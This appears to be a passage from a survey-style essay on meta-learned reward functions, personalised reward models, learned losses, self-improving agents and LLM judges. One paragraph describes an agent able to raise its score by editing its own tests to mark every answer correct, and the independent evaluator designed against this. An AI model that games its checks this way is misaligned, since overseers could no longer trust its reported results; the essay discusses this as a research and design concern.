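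The first test was a map game with 100 kinds of object. Each task used three of them, one as the goal and two as obstacles, and the demonstrator preferred dirt to grass. The system received demonstrations on one map and then had to plan on another with the same objects in different places, so memorising the route would not help. With the learned prior, it planned well after fewer than ten demonstrations, while a network trained from scratch needed at least 20 to match it. The learned prior also did best when the objects had not appeared in training.

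The second test used simulated houses, seen in the first person. Some tasks were to walk to an object or a room, and others were to fetch an object and take it somewhere. The system trained on 1,004 tasks and got five demonstrations of each new one. The table gives the percentage of new tasks it completed.

| Method | Fetching, familiar houses | Walking, familiar houses | Fetching, new houses | Walking, new houses |
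|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrator's actions | 0.4 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| Start from one reward function fitted to all training tasks | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| Start from scratch | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| Start from the learned prior | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |
| Learned prior, before any demonstration | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |

The learned prior helped a lot with fetching and only slightly with walking, which a network could already learn from scratch. It had learned how to infer a reward function from a few demonstrations. The last row shows that it had not simply memorised what people usually want, since it was nearly useless for fetching without a demonstration.

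Fitting one reward function to all 1,004 training tasks was worse than having no experience, whereas learning how goals vary across those tasks helped.

### Demonstrations without labels

Xu and colleagues trained on demonstrations sorted by task, but Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, did not need that sorting. Their system uses a single demonstration to infer a context variable m, a short list of numbers that represents the task, and learns one reward function that takes m as an input. The learned function could easily not depend on m, so the training includes a term that increases the mutual information between m and the behaviour that the reward function produces.

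In one test, a simulated point had to get past a barrier to reach a target. After a single demonstration, the researchers moved the barrier to the other side. A new plan based on the inferred reward function scored −9.0, close to the expert's −5.4. A system that imitated demonstrations scored −28.6 because it kept heading for the old gap. A method without m learned a single reward function, which Yu and colleagues describe as an "average" reward, and scored −29.1. When the barrier stayed where it was, imitation scored slightly better than inferring the reward (−6.7 against −7.4), so in this test inferring the reward was an advantage only when the barrier had moved.

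In a harder test, a four-legged robot lost the use of two legs after the demonstration. The method that inferred the reward function scored 153 points, compared with −76 for the method without m and 331 for the expert. So one demonstration was enough to find the right direction to walk in, but the robot still performed far worse than the expert.

### One reward model for people who disagree

Most reward models for language models pool everyone's comparisons, which causes the same averaging problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. A shared reward model scores both styles about equally and satisfies neither user.

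In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the identity of the person choosing. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons, the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning a comparison. The method therefore averages votes without accounting for how much each person gains or loses.

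Their numerical example has three answers, which we can read as having different values for three groups of people.

| Answer | Value to 60% of people | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

40% of people prefer B to A and 90% prefer B to C. Counting B's comparison with itself as one half, B's Borda count is (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.5)/3 = 0.60. The reward model therefore ranks B first, even though most people prefer A to B and A's average value is more than twice as high.

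This also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% who like A best falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.40 and C's would rise to 0.53. A would then come first with 0.57.

Ignoring the size of gains and losses can badly hurt a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to favor those answers, although poorer students may need the grant to afford college.

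Collecting more anonymous comparisons won't necessarily show which answer is better on average. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half of people and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. If B were instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the rest, its average would be −1. Exactly half of people would choose B in both cases, so no method could determine from those choices alone which answer is better on average. Recording who made each choice wouldn't reveal the averages either, but it would let a personalised system give each person the answer they prefer.

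Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of values for each answer. They tested it on data in which half the labels rewarded helpful answers and half rewarded harmless ones. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. Judging each answer by the low end of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A wide range indicates that the labels conflict, but it doesn't identify which user wants which answer.

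### Inferring each user's preferences

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model a hidden variable z for each user, much like Yu and colleagues' m. One network reads a few of the user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over z, and another scores answers for a given z. Training improves predictions of the user's choices and penalises distributions over z that differ greatly from a fixed prior.

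The researchers tested it on simulated users who each judged answers by one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows how often each reward model predicted the user's choice.

| Simulated users | Language model | One shared reward model | Reward model with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Two types | Llama 2 (7B) | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Four types | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

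The gain in the two-type comparison is large partly because the researchers removed every pair of answers on which all users agreed. The two types disagree on every remaining pair, so any prediction from the shared model is wrong for one of them, and the model can't do much better than guessing. People agree about many real answers, where the benefit should be smaller. The four-type result is another reason for caution, because most of the gain disappeared when the number of types doubled.

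A system can also use its distribution over z to choose what to ask. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues chose the questions expected to reveal the most about z, and reached the same performance with half as many questions.

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) point out in *FSPO* that N comparisons can distinguish at most 2^N reward functions. Eight comparisons therefore distinguish at most 256, far fewer than the ways people's tastes could differ, so prior experience is needed to narrow the possibilities. If earlier users have shown that there are only four types of user, two well-chosen comparisons could be enough, as long as the user makes no mistakes.

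### Personalised reward models since 2025

Getting better at judging answers in general alone doesn't enable a reward model to judge which answer suits a particular user. *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a benchmark with human labels, tested a reward model that ranked first on a leading general benchmark. The model beat most chat models on general questions but lost that advantage on many questions whose best answer depended on the user.

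Singh and colleagues treat each user as a task in meta-learning. They put a few of a user's comparisons into a language model's prompt and train the model to predict that user's other comparisons. Training on many users teaches the model to infer a new user's preferences without changing its weights. In one version, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer. Collecting enough real comparisons was impractical, so the researchers generated more than a million with language models. The trained model's answers beat an unpersonalised model's 87% of the time with simulated users and 70% with real people.

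Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, build each user's reward function from a shared set of K simpler ones:

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and φ₁ to φ_K are the shared functions. Only the weights w₁ to w_K differ between users, so the system has far fewer numbers to estimate from a user's few comparisons. MAML supplies the starting weights. Cai and colleagues give more influence to users whose choices the system still predicts badly after adapting, so that people with unusual tastes aren't neglected. They report that their method consistently outperformed earlier ones, including for hard-to-predict users.

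Labels remain scarce even for people who use a system regularly. *PerSPL* (2026) starts with a few real comparisons from each user and adds pseudo-labels, which are the reward model's guesses about which unlabelled answers the user would prefer. Pseudo-labels can make a reward model more consistent, but they contain no new evidence from the user. If the model's first guess about someone is wrong, training on more of its guesses may reinforce the error.

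The most worrying result comes from *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), which compared six personalised reward models, including Poddar and colleagues', on a task where each had labels from the user it was serving. Giving every user someone else's parameters or comparisons changed the quality of the selected texts by at most 0.0008 on ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 of overlap with a reference text. A ranker with a description of the user's tastes but no preference labels matched the best of the six, but swapping users affected it no more than the others. The users may have been too alike, or ROUGE-L may miss the ways they differ. Still, a method could beat an unpersonalised baseline on such data just by learning what suits people in general. Swapping users is a simple check for this, and I think every claim of personalisation should include it.

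### A person unlike the others

Suppose the drafting assistant's next user puts speed first and has a w of 5, well below almost everyone else's. The user's feedback also averages 5. After three pieces of feedback, the assistant's estimate is (100 + 15)/7 = 16.4, which is above 15, so it still hands over the checked draft. The estimate doesn't fall below 15 until the fifth piece. An assistant with no other users to learn from would, on average, have made the right choice after one.

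The experienced assistant is also overconfident. After three pieces of feedback, it puts its typical error at 5.7 minutes, but its estimate is 11.4 minutes too high. If it asks questions only when unsure, it will ask this user too few.

The error eventually fades here because the prior gives some probability to every value of w. Other methods can't recover this way. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) represents a new user as a set of weights on the people in its training data, updates those weights by Bayes' rule and chooses questions that should concentrate them. If the training users' values of w run from 10 to 40, a user with a w of 5 will end up with nearly all the weight on the person at 10. The weights then show little uncertainty, although nobody in the data wants what this user wants. Similarly, if none of the K shared functions in Cai and colleagues'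 method depends on whether an answer names its sources, no choice of weights can represent a user who cares about that, however much influence the training gives to unusual users.

This worry remains despite Xu and colleagues' success with unfamiliar objects, because the tasks still had one goal, two obstacles and a preference for dirt. Their method explicitly assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

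### A bias that everyone shares

Suppose the assistant's screen always lists the quick draft first, and everyone leans towards the first option, so each piece of feedback makes w look 12 minutes lower than it is. After 200 users, the assistant estimates that w averages 13 minutes and reports an error of about 1.2 minutes. It therefore offers new users the quick draft by default, although 91% of them have a w above 15 and would be better off with the checked draft. With 20,000 users, the reported error falls to 0.12 minutes, but the estimate stays at 13. A new user's feedback can't correct the estimate, because it has the same bias and so seems to confirm the prior.

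A designer who suspected the problem could show the checked draft first to half the users and second to the other half. If the lean is equally strong in both directions, the two groups' averages will be 13 and 37, and the designer can work out both the lean and the true average of 25. So experience with many people can expose a bias that varies between people or situations, as long as the feedback model allows for it.

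The methods above all learn something at level 2, but none is built to find such a bias.

| Method | Inferred for each new person or task (level 1) | Learned from earlier ones (level 2) | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf | Reward function | Distribution of reward functions and of consistency | Hyperprior and choice formula |
| Xu and colleagues | Adjusted reward network | Starting weights | Near-optimal routes and size of adjustment steps |
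| Yu and colleagues | Context variable m | How to infer m, and how rewards depend on it | Near-optimal demonstrations |
| Poddar and colleagues | Distribution over z | How to infer z, and how rewards depend on it | Choice formula and prior over z |
| Singh and colleagues | Preferences inferred from the prompt | How to interpret a few comparisons | That synthetic users choose as real ones do |
| Cai and colleagues | Weights on K reward functions | Starting weights and the K functions | Choice formula and the form of the sum |

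Several of these systems learn how to interpret feedback, but only by explaining or predicting demonstrations and choices. Predicting a biased choice accurately does not correct the bias.

### Simulated people

Many of the results for language models depend on simulated users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) compared several kinds of personalised reward model on three benchmarks, two of which were still Poddar and colleagues' sets of simulated users. Each of those users always applies the same standard. A real person may want honesty about a diagnosis but encouragement about a poem, and may be tired when choosing.

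Singh and colleagues took more care to make their simulated users varied. They also rewrote any description of a user that was too vague to yield clear preferences. That makes the preferences easier to learn, but it removes people who haven't made up their minds, and those are the people an assistant has most reason to stay uncertain about. This may partly explain why the win rate fell from 87% with simulated users to 70% with real people, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the first covers three kinds of task and the second only open-ended questions. The 70% win rate is still good evidence that some of what the system learned from simulated users carries over to real people.

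Language models also imitate human judges only roughly. When Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel answers by the standard that human annotators had used, it agreed with the annotators 63% of the time. They note that researchers and annotators had agreed about as often, so much of the disagreement may be ordinary human variation. But a language model's consistent habits, unlike random disagreement, don't average out over a million labels. If the model gives every simulated retired teacher a preference for long answers, the learned prior will include that link, and a real retired teacher who prefers short answers will have to use their first few comparisons to correct it.

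## When the loss function or the judge is learned, what stays fixed?

The personalised reward models learned what each user likes, but their designers still chose the score used to evaluate the models. Other systems go further and learn the judge that marks a language model's answers, the rule that updates a network from experience, or the loss function itself. The learned part often works better than the hand-written one it replaces. Each of these systems still needs a criterion for choosing among candidate judges, rules or losses, and a person has supplied it.

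### Two loops

A system that learns its own loss function has one training loop inside another. The inner loop trains a model, with parameters θ, to minimise a learned loss L. That loss has its own parameters φ, which the outer loop adjusts so that the trained model does well on an outer objective J:

- Inner loop: θ*(φ) = the θ that minimises L(θ; φ)
- Outer loop: φ* = the φ that maximises J(θ*(φ))

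The outer loop finds out how good a loss is by training a model with it and measuring the result with J.

Suppose the drafting assistant has to learn one number, a person's w, and starts from a guess of θ = 0. Its training data record w as 10. The learned loss is φ × (10 − θ)², and the inner loop takes one gradient step of size 0.1, which moves the guess to 2φ. The outer loop minimizes the ordinary squared error, (10 − θ)². At φ = 1 the guess ends at 2 and the squared error is 64. At φ = 5 the guess ends at 10 and the error is 0, so the outer loop selects φ = 5. With this steeper loss, one step from 0 also reaches any other recorded value of w.

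Suppose the record is wrong and the person's true w is 25. The outer loop still settles on φ = 5, and the assistant reaches the wrong answer in one step instead of many. The learned loss succeeds equally well whether the record is right or wrong, so by Bayes' rule its success doesn't change the probability that the record is right.

### Rewards that differ from the goal

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, give an early definition of the outer problem. They start with a fitness function, which scores an agent's whole life, and a distribution of environments. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it. Drawing on evolution, they suggest that animals find play and exploration rewarding because these activities helped their ancestors reproduce.

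In one experiment, a simulated agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a reward for every combination of hunger and thirst:

| State | Best reward found |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
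| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty, which gives it an immediate reason to drink. Agents with this reward function were fitter than agents with any reward function based on hunger alone, even though fitness measured only hunger. The size of the penalty mattered a lot. Agents with some other reward functions spent far more time not thirsty but were less fit.

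A proxy that differs from the true objective can therefore be better than the true objective for training a limited learner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with inverse reward design, where the designer is the limited one and may have written the wrong function by mistake. The reward function alone doesn't show whether the designer chose a proxy deliberately or made a mistake. Someone who took the thirst penalty literally would wrongly conclude that water was part of the goal.

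### Learned losses

Houthooft and colleagues (2018), in *Evolved Policy Gradients*, learned a loss function for simulated robots. Their outer objective was the reward an agent earned after training. They couldn't write that reward as an explicit function of φ, so they used a form of trial and error called evolution strategies:

1. Make many slightly different versions of the loss.
2. Train a new agent from scratch with each version, on a randomly chosen task, such as hopping with unfamiliar gravity and friction.
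3. Measure how much reward each trained agent earns.
4. Move φ towards the versions whose agents earned the most, and repeat.

Training at first mixed in a hand-written loss, then gradually phased it out. The final learned loss trained agents faster than a standard method, and it worked on some tasks outside the range used to learn it.

In most of their tasks, the learned loss used the agent's recent observations and actions but not the reward, and relied on what had earned reward in earlier tasks. Where the reward depended on something the agent couldn't observe, such as whether a robot should hop forwards or backwards, the researchers had to include the reward in the loss's inputs. Without that input, a loss would keep training agents for the old goal if a new task rewarded something else.

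Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, find φ by gradient descent, much as in the example with w. They take a training step with the learned loss, measure an ordinary task loss afterwards, and work out how a small change in φ would have altered the result. The task loss can also include information that won't be available later, such as expert demonstrations or a bonus for exploring. Once φ is fixed, new models can train without the task loss or the extra information, but training then no longer measures the score that justified the learned loss.

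### A learning rule from 103 games

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach on a much larger scale at Google DeepMind. Its system, DiscoRL, uses a neural network called a meta-network to define the loss for an agent's actions and predictions. The meta-network starts out random, so at first it is useless as a learning rule. A large population of agents learns with it, each in its own environment, and the outer loop adjusts it in the direction that would have improved their performance. The agents also make predictions whose meaning no designer specified. The researchers found that, after training, some of these predictions anticipated events such as large rewards.

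DiscoRL first learned a rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games, and this rule was tested on two other collections of games. Those collections were then added to the training set, and DiscoRL learned a second rule, Disco103, from all 103 games. Both rules could train agents in games that had not been used to discover them, and DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing methods on several benchmarks. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) reports that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 processor cores. The best version of Disco57 came after about 600 million steps in each game, or roughly 34 billion in total.

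The reward in each game stayed fixed throughout, but Luo tested how Disco103 responds when the reward changes. When he reversed the sign of the reward partway through training, so that whatever had earned points now lost them, agents trained with Disco103 still finished close to the maximum score. So did agents trained with an older hand-written algorithm. In a simple catching game, Disco103 also worked well when he multiplied every reward by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. These qualities are useful in a learning rule, but they also show that Disco103 will train an agent for a goal or for its opposite.

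A game's rewards can improve a learning rule even when nobody has any reason to want a high score in that game. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used the DiscoRL method on 16 artificial games in which random neural networks determined what happened after each action and how much reward the agent received. Half of the reward depended on whether the agent had followed a randomly generated strategy, and half on a random score for the state it reached next.

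The resulting rule nevertheless trained better agents than the untrained rule on all 26 test games, including six designed by people. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the average score rose from −185 to 47, still well below the 188 that a standard algorithm reached. This was only one run, and Gaspard had selected the games because the standard algorithm could learn them. But the result shows that a learning rule can improve even when its training rewards are not worth pursuing.

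Language models now search for learning rules too. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) lets them propose any executable rule that produces valid changes to a network's parameters, while the network's design, the optimiser and the training loop stay the same. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), the evolved algorithms had a median improvement of 39.8% over a standard algorithm on 17 simulated robot tasks. On one pushing task, the average score rose from 5 to 1,825, but scores varied between runs by about as much. In each case, the task's own reward determined what counted as an improvement.

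### Learners that rewrite themselves

If people still have to design the outer loop, another loop could learn it, and a further loop could learn that one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this leads to an endless series of levels. Their alternative is a single system that can change every part of itself, including the part that makes the changes. This idea goes back several decades.

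Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a machine that may rewrite any of its code, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Schmidhuber's *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) adds that the machine could even delete its own proof-searching code if it first proved that this was worthwhile. The user can choose any utility function. Because the machine judges every rewrite by its current utility function, it would change that function only if the change scored well under the current one. An error in the utility function would therefore not, by itself, lead the machine to correct it.

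Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, because useful proofs of this kind are too hard to find. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) tries changes out instead of proving that they help. A neural network outputs changes to all its own weights, including the weights that produce those changes. The system keeps a collection of versions of the network and runs those with a higher average reward more often, which gives them more chances to modify themselves.

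From a random start, the network learned to choose the better of two slot machines after about 40 rounds of modification and selection. On a harder task, balancing a pole, it improved faster than a similar system that changed its weights at random, which suggests it had also become better at modifying itself. When the researchers occasionally swapped the two slot machines, the network learned to switch its choice, but only if it received the reward as an input.

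Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their selection procedure is a small outer loop. Whether we call it one makes little difference to what stays fixed, because average reward determines which versions run, and no version can change how the system measures reward.

Self-improving agents built from language models have the same limit. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own code, tests the new versions on programming tasks and keeps an archive of those that work. It can't change how it maintains the archive or chooses which version to modify next. Zhang and colleagues note that the agent's instructions on what to improve also come from a fixed procedure. The design relies on programming skill being much the same as skill at self-improvement. An agent that learned to write better poetry wouldn't necessarily get better at editing its own code.

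The hyperagents can also edit the improvement procedure. Starting from a simple program, they added features such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance. An improvement procedure developed on paper reviewing and robotics also produced better agents for grading mathematics, a task it hadn't encountered. But the language model, tasks and evaluation method stayed fixed, and in the main experiments so did the method for choosing which agent to modify.

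An agent that can edit its own tests can raise its score from 40% to 100% by marking every answer correct, and no real improvement could score higher. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) therefore requires an independent evaluator, a set of tasks and a scoring criterion that the improvement procedure can't read, train on or modify. The procedure uses its own stored experience to decide which changes to keep, and the evaluator measures whether the resulting robots actually improve. This can expose changes that looked like improvements in the stored experience but weren't, though it relies on the scoring criterion being correct.

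### Judges of judges

Language models do many jobs for which no exact test exists, such as giving advice. Developers often have another language model judge the answers, or have the same model do it. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to improve the judge along with the answers. One model, with 8 billion parameters, played three roles:

1. As the actor, it writes seven answers to each prompt.
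2. As the judge, it scores every answer 11 times, using a five-point rubric. The average scores determine which answers the actor should learn to prefer.
3. As the meta-judge, it looks at the answer whose scores varied most, compares the judgments two at a time, and picks the more accurate in each pair. The judge learns to prefer the judgments that win.

The model then trains on these preferences and starts another round. It needed no new human data apart from some human-ranked answers used to prepare it for judging. After four rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4. Without the meta-judge, it reached 35.5%.

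The judge improved less clearly. On one test, its agreement with GPT-4 rose from 55.8% to 64.5% over the four rounds, but a model trained without the meta-judge reached 64.4%. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, then fell in later rounds. Wu and colleagues suggest that it fell because the model's answers had become too different from the human-written ones.

The meta-judge also became biased. When two judgments gave different scores, it favoured the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round of training. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7, which left little room to distinguish good answers from excellent ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. They had also noticed that the judge favoured long answers, so they added a rule that chose the shortest of the top-scoring ones. The same model filled all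 three roles and shared this bias, so people had to notice it and write the correction.

The rubric never changed. It awards a point, for example, if an answer is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective. The meta-judge is prompted to choose the judgment that follows the rubric more accurately, so even a perfect meta-judge could only make the judge better at applying it. If users don't care whether an answer sounds like an AI assistant, the extra layer of judging won't reveal that.

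### Letting the judge change

Researchers have since begun to let the rubric change too. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counts 318 papers on how AI systems evaluate themselves, 82% of them from 2026. Some describe research agents that revise their own rubrics, and others models that evaluate judges. The survey argues that every self-improvement loop substitutes some signal for human judgement, and that the quality of this signal limits how good the loop can become.

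Some reward models now reason in writing before they give a score. DeepSeek described one in 2025 that first writes principles suited to the question, then uses them to criticise the answers. The model can write new principles for every question, but it learns which ones to write from whether its final scores agree with existing preference labels.

Other systems differ mainly in where they get their corrections. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) describes several that work with images or computer screens. MagicGUI-RMS retrains its reward model on cases where it disagrees with a general-purpose evaluator. JarvisEvo adjusts its judge of edited images to match human scores, while RewardHarness revises its judging skills and tools after it ranks images in the wrong order. A judge corrected by a second model can learn that model's mistakes, so human scores are a safer source, provided the people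 scoring know what to look for.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in making the judge part of the search. Its system evolves both the agents that do a task and the agents that judge their work. It divides the search into periods and keeps one judge fixed during each, so all the agents in that period face the same standard. Meanwhile, it develops rival judges and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with human labels or other known answers. At the end of the period, the judge with the best anchor score takes over, and the system deletes the scores that depended on the old judge.

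The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each judge's accuracy that accounts for how many examples it was tested on. With the estimate at the 5th percentile, a judge that gets 90 of 100 examples right scores about 0.84 and beats one that gets 19 of 20 right, which scores about 0.79. The researchers also prove that if every measured anchor score is within 3 percentage points of the true one, choosing the highest measured score can lower the true score by at most 6 points.

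On a programming benchmark, an evolved coder with an evolved code reviewer passed 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search whose evaluation stayed fixed. In mathematics, an evolved grader wrote its own rubric of milestones and did better than fixed graders. For scientific papers, the acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but a panel of AI reviewers decided which papers to accept, and their approval is weaker evidence of quality than a program passing its tests.

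The anchor still determines what counts as a good judge. For judging papers, the anchor is a set of past decisions to accept or reject. If the reviewers who made those decisions favoured fashionable topics, a rival judge that also favours such topics will score better on the anchor and replace the current judge.

Iacob and colleagues recognise that the anchor may also limit how good a judge can become, so they add another test. When a new judge takes over, the system collects AI-written papers that the old judge had accepted and rewards later judges for rejecting them. This corrected an obvious leniency and produced a reviewer that was equally strict with human and AI-written papers. However, the designers assumed that the collected papers deserve rejection, and the search could not check this assumption, even though some of the papers may have been good.

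Using the numbering from earlier, where level 1 is the objective that scores outputs and level 2 is the method for learning it, these systems compare as follows:

| System | Highest level learned | Fixed above it |
|---|---|---|
| Singh, Lewis and Barto | Level 1: the reward used in training | Fitness function |
| Houthooft and colleagues; Bechtle and colleagues | Level 1: the loss used in training | Final reward or task loss |
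| Oh and colleagues | Level 1: the loss used in training | Rewards of the 103 games |
| Kirsch and Schmidhuber | Level 0, and how to improve at it | Reward, and selection by average reward |
| Zhang and colleagues | Level 0, and how to improve at it | Tasks and evaluation |
| Wu and colleagues | Level 1: the judge | Rubric and the meta-judge's instructions |
| Iacob and colleagues | Level 2: how to build a better judge | Anchor and the rule for replacing judges |

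Self-referential learners look as if they should reach the highest level, because they can learn how to learn without end. But all that learning concerns how to score well, and the score stays where it was. Iacob and colleagues' system can go higher in this numbering because it treats the judge as something that could be wrong and has data with which to correct it. (What agents themselves come to pursue under such training is a separate question.)

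### Written specifications

AI companies also describe in ordinary language how their models should behave. A written specification can serve as the rubric for a judge, and people can read it, argue about it and rewrite it. For example, in Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and compares answers according to written principles, and its comparisons train a reward model.

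In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, which explains its reasons more than it lists rules. Anthropic wrote that parts of it would probably turn out to be wrong and that it intended to keep revising the text. It asks outside experts and Claude models for comments, but Anthropic decides what goes in. In the numbering used here, the text is at level 1, and Anthropic's staff work at level 2 when they notice that the text leads to bad behaviour and change it.

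The public has also had some influence. In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them, and trained an experimental model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people about its specification, the Model Spec, and adopted some of the changes suggested by their answers. Both companies chose how to ask the public and what to do with the answers.

Comments from a model are harder to interpret, because training on the text affects the model's judgment of it. Suppose a model would approve of a passage 95% of the time if the passage were right and 90% of the time if it were wrong. If Anthropic's staff are 80% confident in the passage, the model's approval should raise their confidence only to 81%. An objection should lower it to 67%, because the model objects to a wrong passage twice as often as to a right one. Anthropic similarly writes in the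 constitution that it doesn't treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right, and that it wants to hear where Claude disagrees. Claude's objections can lead to a revision only if people at Anthropic find them convincing.

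## What do agents trained on many objectives learn to pursue?

A fixed score determines which behaviour training strengthens, but not what the trained agent ends up pursuing. An agent trained on thousands of tasks with different rewards can't memorise a single goal, so it has to work out what earns reward in each new situation. This makes it a learner with its own uncertainty about the objective. Its developers shape that uncertainty only indirectly, through the tasks they choose.

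### Finding out which task it is

In memory-based meta-learning, developers train one network on many short episodes. Each episode uses a random task, and nobody tells the network which one. The network's weights stay fixed during an episode (unlike in MAML, which adjusts them for each task), so it has to store what it learns about the current task in its memory.

Suppose the drafting assistant is such a network, each episode covers one user, and the network predicts which draft the user will pick next. In training, 90% of users put care first and pick the checked draft 80% of the time. The other 10% put speed first and pick it 30% of the time. In about 250 of 1,000 episodes, the user picks the quick draft first; 180 of these users are care-first and 70 are speed-first. On the next pick, 144 of the care-first users and 21 of the speed-first users choose the checked draft, for a total of 165.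 To get the lowest loss, the network therefore has to predict a checked draft with probability 165/250 = 0.66 after one quick pick.

Bayes' rule gives the same number. It lowers the probability that the user puts care first from 0.90 to 0.72, and 0.72 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.66. The network can get this result without the formula by matching the frequencies in its training data.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derive this in general. Let P(θ) be the share of training episodes that use task θ, let τ be a whole sequence of observations, and let π(τ) be the probability that the network gives to that sequence. The loss is −log π(τ), so the average loss over training is

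Σ P(θ) Σ P(τ|θ) × (−log π(τ)) = −Σ P(τ) log π(τ), where P(τ) = Σ P(θ) P(τ|θ).

A predictor that used P(τ) itself would have a loss of −Σ P(τ) log P(τ). The network's extra loss is the difference, Σ P(τ) log (P(τ)/π(τ)), which is never negative and is zero only if π and P are the same. The best possible predictor is therefore P(τ), a mixture of what each task predicts, weighted by how common the task is. Once some observations are in, the mixture predicts the next one with

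π(next | past) = Σ P(θ | past) × P(next | θ, past),

where P(θ | past) is the posterior from Bayes' rule. The training distribution acts as the prior. If half the training users had put speed first, the same network would have predicted a checked draft with probability 0.41 after one quick draft, instead of 0.66.

The derivation also limits how much worse the mixture does on a rare task than a predictor that knew the task from the start. The total extra loss is at most log(1/P(θ)). For a kind of user who makes up one in 1,000 training episodes, this bound is about 10 bits, however long the episode lasts. The bound doesn't cover a kind of user who never appears in training, because Ortega and colleagues assume that the true task is one of the training tasks.

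### Comparing trained networks with exact Bayesian ones

Real training may not reach the lowest possible loss. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) therefore tested networks on 14 tasks simple enough to have a known exact solution. Ten were prediction tasks. In the other four, an agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts, so it had to balance trying both machines against playing the one that looked better.

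The researchers gave a trained network and an exact Bayesian predictor the same observations and measured how much their predictions differed. For the slot machines, they compared total rewards instead, because more than one strategy can be optimal. On average over ten networks per task, the trained agents were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones. The networks started from different random weights and behaved differently early in training, but they all converged on the Bayesian solution.

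Two agents can behave alike but compute their answers differently, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' memories. If each machine either pays out or doesn't, an exact Bayesian agent only needs to remember the wins and losses on each machine, while the network's memory contains hundreds of numbers. The researchers trained another network to translate one agent's memory into the other's, then checked whether the translated memory produced the right outputs. It approximately did in both directions, so each agent could simulate the other.

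The memories often matched no more closely after training than before, possibly because even an untrained network of this type retains traces of its inputs. The match between outputs is better evidence and, together with the behavioural results, makes a good case that ordinary training can produce Bayesian inference that nobody programmed, at least in small tasks drawn from the training distribution.

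### Acting on a belief about the reward

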